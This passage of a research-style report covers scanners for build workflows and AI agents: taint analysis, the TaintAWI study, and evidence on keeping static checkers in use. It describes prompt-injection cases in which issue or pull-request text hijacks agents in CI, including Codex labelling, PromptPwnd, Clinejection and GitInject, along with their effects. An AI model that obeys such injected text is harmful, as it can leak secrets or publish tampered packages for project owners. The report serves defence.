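| scorecard | `pull_request_target` with a checkout of the proposed code | 16 | 11 |
| semgrep | `pull_request_target` with a checkout of the proposed code | 15 | 10 |

zizmor's rule resembles a warning about every agent that reads web pages, while the scorecard and semgrep rules require a combination. The narrower rules produce far fewer findings, but they can miss variants. semgrep missed a checkout that scorecard found because the workflow chose the version with a conditional expression.

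To measure accuracy, the researchers labelled 54 workflows by hand. Across the seven kinds of weakness that both zizmor and poutine cover, zizmor had a precision of 23% and a recall of 59%, while poutine had a precision of 57% and a recall of 11%. Only three of the labelled weaknesses involved privileged triggers, too few to rank the scanners on this hazard. Semgrep found one of the three.

The scanners were much more precise about unpinned dependencies, which are references to outside code that can change without notice. Precision on these ranged from 89% to 100% across five scanners. The file shows whether a workflow pins a version, but whether a permission is excessive depends on what the job needs, which the file may not show. For the same reason, agent scanners will probably be more precise about unpinned servers than about private data.

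Strangers can also attack through text. If a workflow copies a pull request's title into a shell command, someone can put a command in the title. ARGUS, which Muralee and colleagues presented in 2023, finds such cases with taint analysis. It marks every value that an outsider controls, then follows it through variables, step outputs and reused code to see whether it reaches a command. GitHub's CodeQL can also do this for workflows. Fares and colleagues left ARGUS out of their comparison because its developers had not updated it for over two years, and CodeQL because part of it isn't open source.

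### Agents inside build workflows

Many projects now use GitHub Actions workflows to run language models that sort issues, review changes or fix failing tests. In *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) collected 13,392 workflows that use AI components and built TaintAWI, a taint analyser for them.

One of their examples comes from the repository of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. When anyone opened an issue, the workflow copied its title and text into a prompt and asked Codex to choose labels. A second job passed the answer to a script, which applied the labels through GitHub's command-line program. An attacker could try to use the issue to influence the agent while it ran, or to influence the script through the agent's answer. The Codex component can restrict who starts it, but the workflow set `allow-users: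 "*"`, which allows everyone.

Existing taint analysers stop tracking data when it reaches the model, because the model doesn't copy its input to its output predictably. TaintAWI assumes that if a stranger's text enters the prompt, the stranger may control the whole answer. It also checks whether a stranger can start the workflow. It counts a rule that admits only people with write access as protection, but not an instruction telling the model to ignore prompt injection.

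TaintAWI flagged 519 workflows, and the researchers judged 496 of them exploitable, a precision of 95.6%, by reviewing the files rather than attacking live projects. Without its check on who can start a workflow, TaintAWI would have flagged 881 workflows, and precision would have been about 56%. The researchers formally reported 85 cases and received responses to 26, of which maintainers accepted or fixed 24.

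| Tool | Alerts | Confirmed cases found, out of 496 |
|---|---|---|
| TaintAWI | 519 | 496 |
| Prompt Injection Scanner | 2,079 | 78 |
| CodeQL | 1,486 | 76 |
| Aikido's Opengrep rules | 1,658 | 73 |
| ARGUS | 831 | 66 |

This comparison favours TaintAWI because all 496 cases came from its own reports. Wang and colleagues added prompts to the places that ARGUS and CodeQL check, but they didn't extend either tool to follow a model's answer into a script. Of the 103 cases in which a stranger's text could influence an agent directly, CodeQL found 76 and ARGUS found 66. The researchers also reviewed 400 alerts that only the other four tools raised and found 13 real cases that TaintAWI missed. There were up to 5,800 such alerts, so TaintAWI may have missed nearly 200 cases if the sample is representative.

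In 393 of the 496 cases, the workflow used `actions/ai-inference`, a component that sends a prompt to a model and returns text. The model has no tools, so a scanner that labels only an agent's tools would find nothing dangerous. The danger comes from the next step, which acts on the returned text. A checker for such systems has to examine the program that receives the model's output.

The possible harm also differed from the trifecta's usual data leak. In 79% of the cases, an attacker could change something on GitHub, such as a label, a comment or a file, and in 62% the attacker could influence a shell command or another tool. The researchers recorded only four cases in which an attack could directly send data over the network, although a hijacked shell could often do that too. A rule that flags untrusted input combined with the power to change state would therefore catch many workflows that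 a rule about private data would miss.

Real attacks and demonstrations have followed both patterns. Wang and colleagues cite a series of cases, which the security company Aikido named PromptPwnd, in which text from issues or pull requests reached agents that could run commands, and secrets leaked. In Clinejection, which Snyk analysed, the attacker started with a prompt injection in an issue, then tampered with files that GitHub had cached for later jobs. This gave the attacker access to the workflow that publishes the software, which let them publish an unauthorised package.

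A pull request can even supply the agent's configuration. *GitInject* (2026) describes an attack in which a stranger adds a configuration file to a pull request. The workflow checks out the proposed code, and the agent loads the file as instructions with a higher priority than ordinary text. A scanner that examined the main branch would read a different configuration from the one the agent uses. The workflow should therefore load the agent's settings from the main branch and treat the proposed version only as text to review.

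### What carries over to other agents

InfraSecure and TaintAWI both became more precise by using context. An agent's owner could similarly give a scanner lists of trusted mail recipients and of who can write to each source the agent reads. These lists also need checking, since an attacker may gain control of a trusted address, as happened with the expired domain on Salesforce's list.

Owners' verdicts on findings are also useful for improving rules, provided the scanner records whether an owner rejected a finding because the label was wrong, because there was no working attack or because they accepted the risk. Owners of Puppet projects could often tell at a glance whether a username was secret. An agent's owner may not have such clear evidence about a rare attack, so a high rejection rate is a weaker reason to delete a combination rule than a username rule.

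Path analysis is harder to apply to agents. An ordinary workflow runs its steps in a written order, and expressions in the file show most of the data that passes between them. If a taint analyser finds no route from an issue to a command, that is reasonable evidence that none exists. An agent decides during the run what to read and which tool to call next, so finding no route in its configuration is weaker evidence.

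One of Wang and colleagues' recommendations illustrates the difference. They advise developers to put only the issue's number in the prompt and let the agent fetch the text with a restricted command. This keeps a stranger's words out of the developer's instructions, which may help the model tell the two apart. But the agent still reads the issue, as it did in the GitHub MCP attack, and can still follow instructions in it. TaintAWI would no longer find a route, because a stranger can't write the issue's number. A capability scanner would find the hazard only if it labeled the command that fetches the issue as untrusted input.

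## What makes teams keep a checker switched on

If a team gets tired of a checker and turns it off or stops reading its findings, the checker's precision and recall no longer matter. Software companies have had this problem with tools that look for bugs in ordinary code, and several have published accounts of it.

### Effective false positives

*Tricorder* (Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, 2015) describes a system that shows warnings to Google's developers. It defines an effective false positive as any report that a user chooses not to act on, whether or not the report is correct. A later Google article, *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018), explains how this differs from the usual meaning. A correct warning is an effective false positive if the developer doesn't understand it and does nothing, but an incorrect one isn't if the developer makes the suggested change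 anyway because it makes the code easier to read.

For N agent findings, let W, X and A again count wrong labels, findings with no working attack and accepted risks. Let U be the number of correct findings that owners ignore for any other reason, such as a confusing message or an expensive fix. Leaving aside wrong findings that lead to a useful change,

effective false-positive rate = (W + X + A + U) / N

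Developers rarely know a scanner's formal precision, but they know how often its findings have led them to do something useful. A correct finding that calls for no action takes as much time to read as a wrong one. A scanner can therefore do well in its makers' tests and still lose its users, as might have happened with SLIC, a Puppet linter whose warnings project owners mostly rejected.

### Evidence from Coverity, Google and Facebook

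In 2002, Coverity began selling a bug finder that had grown out of academic research, and by the end of 2009 it had about 700 customers. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey et al., 2010) reports that a false-positive rate above 30% easily causes problems. People start to ignore the tool and miss true bugs among the false ones. As they lose trust, they also dismiss complicated but real bugs as false, which lowers their trust further. Coverity aimed for a rate below 20% in its stable checks. About three false reports at the start could be enough for a customer to write off the tool.

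These limits come from sales experience, not an experiment, but Bessey and colleagues had a strong incentive to get them right and changed the product accordingly. Customers often called a bug report false because they didn't understand it, so Coverity dropped some analyses whose results were too hard to explain.

Johnson, Song and colleagues interviewed 20 developers for *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (2013). All 20 thought static analysis tools were useful, but 19 complained that the results were hard to understand, 17 that the tools were hard to customise, and 15 that they didn't fit into their work. Fourteen complained about the output, including false positives and the number of warnings. Every participant had used such a tool, so the interviews don't explain why other developers never try one.

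Google failed three times to get its developers to use FindBugs, a bug finder for Java. In 2006 it put the results of a nightly scan on a dashboard, which few people visited. In 2009 hundreds of engineers spent a week reviewing 3,954 warnings. Of those warnings, 44% led to bug reports but only 16% were fixed. Many of the bugs were real but not important enough to fix. Google then showed the warnings during code review, where a colleague checks each change before it takes effect. Developers lost confidence in the tool because it showed too many warnings they saw no reason to act on, and colleagues saw different warnings because each developer could change the settings.

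Tricorder, which replaced this system, also shows warnings during code review, but it monitors how developers respond. A reviewer can click "Please fix" or "Not useful", and the author of the change can click "Apply fix". Sadowski and colleagues calculate

not-useful rate = not useful / (not useful + please fix + apply fix)

A check with a rate of 10% or more goes on probation, and its developer has to improve it. Google may immediately switch off a check with a rate above 25%. In 2014 the combined rate for all checks was typically around 5%.

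That figure probably understates the effective false-positive rate, because it doesn't count warnings that developers silently ignore. On an average day, Tricorder produced about 93,000 findings, of which 716 received a "Please fix" click and 48 a "Not useful" click. Most of the others were on unchanged lines, where reviewers don't see findings by default, but Google couldn't measure how many warnings people saw and ignored. The 10% limit was somewhat arbitrary at first, although it later seemed to suit developers.

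Facebook had a clearer result with Infer, a tool that finds crashes and other errors. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019) describes how the Infer team first ran it every night on the whole Android codebase and assigned 20 to 30 of the issues to developers. Developers fixed almost none of them, although the team believed fewer than 20% of the reports were false. When Infer commented on each change during code review, the fix rate rose to over 70%. An earlier Facebook announcement put the rate at around 80%.

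Developers told the team that a report about old code made them stop their current work and remember something else. The right person to fix an old problem was also hard to find, and sometimes that person had left the company.

The comparison wasn't a controlled experiment. The batch was small, and the nightly scan covered old code while the review comments covered new code, so the reports differed in more than timing. Errors in old code have already survived testing and use, so they tend to be less important. In a Google survey, developers considered 74% of the issues found while compiling new code to be real problems, compared with 21% of those found in code already checked in. The Facebook result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from timing alone, but it strongly supports showing people the problems their own changes introduce while they are still working on those changes.

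### Report what a change adds

For an agent, the equivalent of code review is a check that runs whenever someone proposes a change to its tools or settings. If the check reports only newly broken rules, it can miss changes that make an existing violation worse. Suppose Dana's office assistant already violates the trifecta rule, and a colleague proposes adding a tool for posting to a public forum. The check would report nothing, because the assistant violates the same rule as before, even though an attacker would have another way to get data out.

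The checker should therefore remember which tool supplies each label. Let V(c) be the set of triples (rule, label, tool) for which configuration c violates the rule, the rule includes the label, and the tool carries it. The check then reports

V(new) \ V(old)

For the forum tool, this is a single triple consisting of the trifecta rule, the outbound channel, and the new tool. If a change completes the trifecta for the first time, all its triples are new, and the checker should group them into one finding.

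A remote server can add a tool without anyone proposing a change, so the comparison should also run on a schedule. Workloft, a small company that runs its own agents, runs a similar daily check on whole packages. The check compares 60 skills, plugins and local server packages with stored fingerprints and alerts the team only when something is new, changed or missing (Alfred and Bob, 2026, *We pinned every AI skill we run to a hash*).

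A scanner that uses a language model to label tools may label the same tool differently on different days, which would produce new findings for unchanged agents. Coverity's customers disliked unstable findings so much that the company tried to keep changes below 5% of findings per release. One customer had fixed about 1,200 of 2,400 reported errors when an upgrade raised the total to 3,600, and the manager was furious. An agent scanner can avoid much of this instability by storing each label and asking the model again only when the tool's definition changes. If a new version of the scanner finds more problems, it should list them separately from findings caused by an owner's change.

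Teams still need to decide what to do about old findings. According to Bessey and colleagues, companies with more than about 1,000 bugs usually record the existing ones as a baseline and fix only new ones. This is sensible for old code, because editing code that has worked for years may break it. The argument is weaker for agents, because a year without an attack is poor evidence that a dangerous combination is safe, and removing an unused tool from a configuration is usually easier than rewriting old code. A baseline for agents should therefore set a deadline for reviewing each entry.

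### Name the smallest fix

The developers Johnson and colleagues interviewed complained most often about missing or poor suggested fixes. Google's code-review tool offers fixes that developers can apply with a click, and by January 2018 they did so about 3,000 times a day.

For a combination rule, a program can easily calculate how few tools someone would have to remove or restrict. The violation ends when one label in the forbidden set F has no tools left, so the smallest number is

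min over ℓ in F of |{t : ℓ ∈ labels(t)}|

In the office assistant, one tool brings in untrusted text, one reads private data, and two can send data out. Removing one tool is therefore enough to break the dangerous combination, but removing either `web_fetch` or `read_file` would make the task impossible. Restricting both outbound tools disrupts Dana's work much less, although it changes more of the configuration.

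| Fix | Change to the office assistant | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a tool | Drop `web_fetch` or `read_file` | It can no longer compare prices |
| Split the agent | One part reads the web and passes on only checked prices | Someone has to write and maintain the price checker |
| Restrict the network | Allow only fixed supplier pages, and mail only to Dana | Someone has to update the list when a supplier's site moves |

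A scanner can't assess these tradeoffs, so it should list the options and let the owner choose. The finding could read: "This agent can open Dana's documents and send data out through `web_fetch` and `send_mail`. Limiting both to approved destinations would resolve this." Like Access Analyzer's findings, this describes what is possible without rating how bad it is.

The wording of a warning can matter as much as its accuracy. One of Google's checks correctly flagged misuse of a text-formatting function that accepts only the placeholder `%s`. About once a week, a developer who had used another placeholder reported the warning as wrong. The complaints stopped when the team explained in the message that only `%s` works.

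### Block on few rules and warn on the rest

Google lets a check stop a build only if it produces no effective false positives, has an easy fix and concerns correctness rather than style. Before enabling such a check, the team fixes every existing violation in the codebase so that developers don't face hundreds of old errors. Checks that appear during code review may have up to 10% effective false positives.

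Few automatically labelled combination rules would meet either limit. With the error rates measured for MCP-SEC, about 40% of trifecta findings could contain a wrong label, which exceeds Coverity's 30% even before counting findings whose risk an owner has accepted. SkillReact is much further from the limits, with an estimated 18% of its pattern hits valid. A team can reasonably block an agent if a person has confirmed all three labels and nobody has approved an exception. It can also block a tool that has no labels, since the inventory shows directly that they are missing. Findings that depend on a model's guess should start as warnings.

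*A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete* (Churchill, 2026) reports the results of running NVIDIA's SkillSpector on Workloft's skills. The scanner marked 15 as "do not install". Taking these findings literally would have meant removing official plugins from the vendors of the company's tools, which made up almost all of the 15. In November, for *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, Alfred and Bob (2026) read all 276 high and critical findings from a larger scan. They judged 269 to be false, often because a skill's documentation quoted an attack in order to warn against it. Three of the other seven concerned settings that the company keeps broad on purpose, which left four findings worth acting on, or 1.4% of the 276.

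The company still uses the scanner as a gate for new skills, and it blocked nine of ten malicious skills the team had planted. A small team that reads every finding may accept this many false alarms to catch most malicious skills. The nightly scan of skills already in use alerts the team only to findings that nobody has reviewed.

Besides blocking a change or warning its author, a team can send a checker's findings to different people depending on how reliable they are. Facebook does this with Zoncolan, a tool that traces untrusted data through its website's code. The most reliable kinds of finding appear as comments on the developer's change. Less certain ones go to the security engineer on duty, who can block the change. The rest go on a list for security reviews. Over six months, Zoncolan prevented 211 severe problems during code review and found another 122 through the list. Facebook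 tolerates more false positives for security than for other problems, partly because specialists look at many of the doubtful findings first.

An agent checker could do the same, sending findings with three confirmed labels to the developer changing the agent and findings that depend on an uncertain label to a security reviewer. MCP-SEC's reviewers needed only 21 seconds per tool, so the security reviewer could often settle the label before anyone contacts the developer.

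### Exceptions and owners

Several developers in Johnson and colleagues' study wanted to set a warning aside without switching off the whole rule. One wanted to record a judgement, for example that a warning isn't a problem now but could become one under certain conditions. An exception with an expiry date does this for agents, and it is more useful if it also states a condition. Dana's exception might hold only while the documents folder contains no payroll files.

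Workloft makes exceptions slightly inconvenient. A changed skill has to wait 14 days before the team will trust it again, unless someone overrides the delay with a written reason. Short expiry dates on exceptions can backfire, because owners who have to renew the same exception every month will probably stop thinking about it. If people nearly always renew a rule's exceptions, the team should review the rule, because most of its findings are effective false positives by Google's definition.

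Each finding also needs an owner who can fix it, and the developer of a single server can rarely fix a dangerous combination. The best default owner is the person who proposed the change that completed the combination, because they know why the agent needs the new tool. If they leave, the finding should pass to whoever maintains the agent. *How to Keep the AI Agent Skills Inventory Honest* (Trent, 2026) recommends storing skills in a shared code repository with a CODEOWNERS file, which lists who has to review changes to each folder. The same file can name the owner of each agent's configuration.

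When a label is wrong, the finding should go to the scanner's developers instead. At Facebook, a security engineer who finds a false alarm files a task for the Zoncolan team and explains the mistake. At Google, clicking "Not useful" leads to a prepared bug report for the team responsible for the check.

### When the product needs all three capabilities

The most serious objection to this advice is that some products, such as mail assistants, need all three capabilities. If the owner can't remove any of them, every trifecta warning about the product is an effective false positive, even if the labels are accurate. Google's policy would then require switching the rule off.

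Some owners can still reduce the damage. Besides limits on senders and recipients like Meta's, the Frontier Model Forum suggests limiting which parts of the inbox a mail assistant can open. A company's support assistant can't choose its senders, but it may not need access to the finance team's mail. Removing that access leaves all three labels in place, so a checker that compares only labels would miss the improvement. The checker should also record the scope of each capability, and the team should count a finding as acted on if the owner narrows that scope. An exception that leaves the scope unchanged shouldn't count, or any rule could reach a rate of zero without making an agent safer.

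Deciding once per product also helps. If a company runs 500 copies of the same assistant, a security reviewer can grant one exception for the shared configuration, and the checker can then report only copies that differ from that configuration.

The objection is right for an assistant that must read mail from anyone, search the whole inbox and write to anyone. No configuration change is acceptable, and repeating the warning at every deployment will only teach people to ignore it. The check still identifies the agents that most need controls at run time, but the security team needs that list more than the developer does. The Frontier Model Forum similarly suggests avoiding the full trifecta in higher-risk uses and acknowledges that restrictions can make an agent less useful.

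Nobody seems to have published the share of working agents that need all three capabilities, so how often the objection applies is unknown. Three of Workloft's seven accurate findings were deliberately broad settings. That is consistent with the objection applying often, but the sample is tiny and the scanner wasn't checking for the trifecta.

### Use in 2026

Automatic scanning is now routine at ClawHub, the skill registry. Xiong and Zhang found that 99.5% of its 65,175 listings in June 2026 had at least one automated review status, and each of the three scanners covered more than 97%. These scanners assess skills one at a time. Because the registry decided to scan the skills, the coverage doesn't show whether users read the results or change their minds about installing a skill.

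Other marketplaces offer less. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026), Anthropic has scanned add-ons for malicious code since August, but only for customers on its Enterprise plan, which requires at least 20 seats. Smaller teams can use the marketplace but have to inspect the code themselves.

Checks for combinations are at an earlier stage. In November 2025, the consultancy Thoughtworks rated toxic flow analysis "Assess" in its Technology Radar, below "Trial" and "Adopt". Thoughtworks' *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2025) calls the technique promising but still in its early stages.

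Official guidance has been slow to reach this level of detail. The US standards agency NIST announced an initiative on AI agents in February 2026, with identity, authorisation and security among its priorities. A month later, Maiti (2026) noted in *Caging the Agents* that NIST had not yet published implementation guidance. The Frontier Model Forum's June brief discusses the trifecta, but it isn't official guidance.

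Maiti also gives one of the few accounts of a configuration audit of agents in real use. A healthcare technology company ran nine agents, and in March 2026 another agent audited their machines for exposed credentials, loose file permissions, differences between machines and missing protections against prompt injection. It reported four high-severity findings, including 12 access keys in one machine's shell settings and credential files that any user of the machine could read. Automated procedures fixed all four the same day, but several medium-severity findings about scattered credential files remained open. Six of the nine machines had nothing above low severity.

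All four urgent fixes took little effort, and none removed a capability from an agent, so the quick response is weak evidence of how owners would react to a trifecta warning. The audit also didn't check for combinations of capabilities. The agents could run commands, query databases and make web requests, and the company was still moving to a system that limits each agent's outbound connections. An agent on a "clean" machine could therefore have had all three trifecta capabilities.

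There appear to be no published figures on how many organisations check for hazardous combinations before deployment, what share of the findings they fix, or how many teams later switch the check off. Scanner download counts are not a substitute, because they include people who try a scanner only once. The most useful evidence would be a record like Google's, showing for each rule how many findings people saw, how many led to a change and how many ended in an exception.
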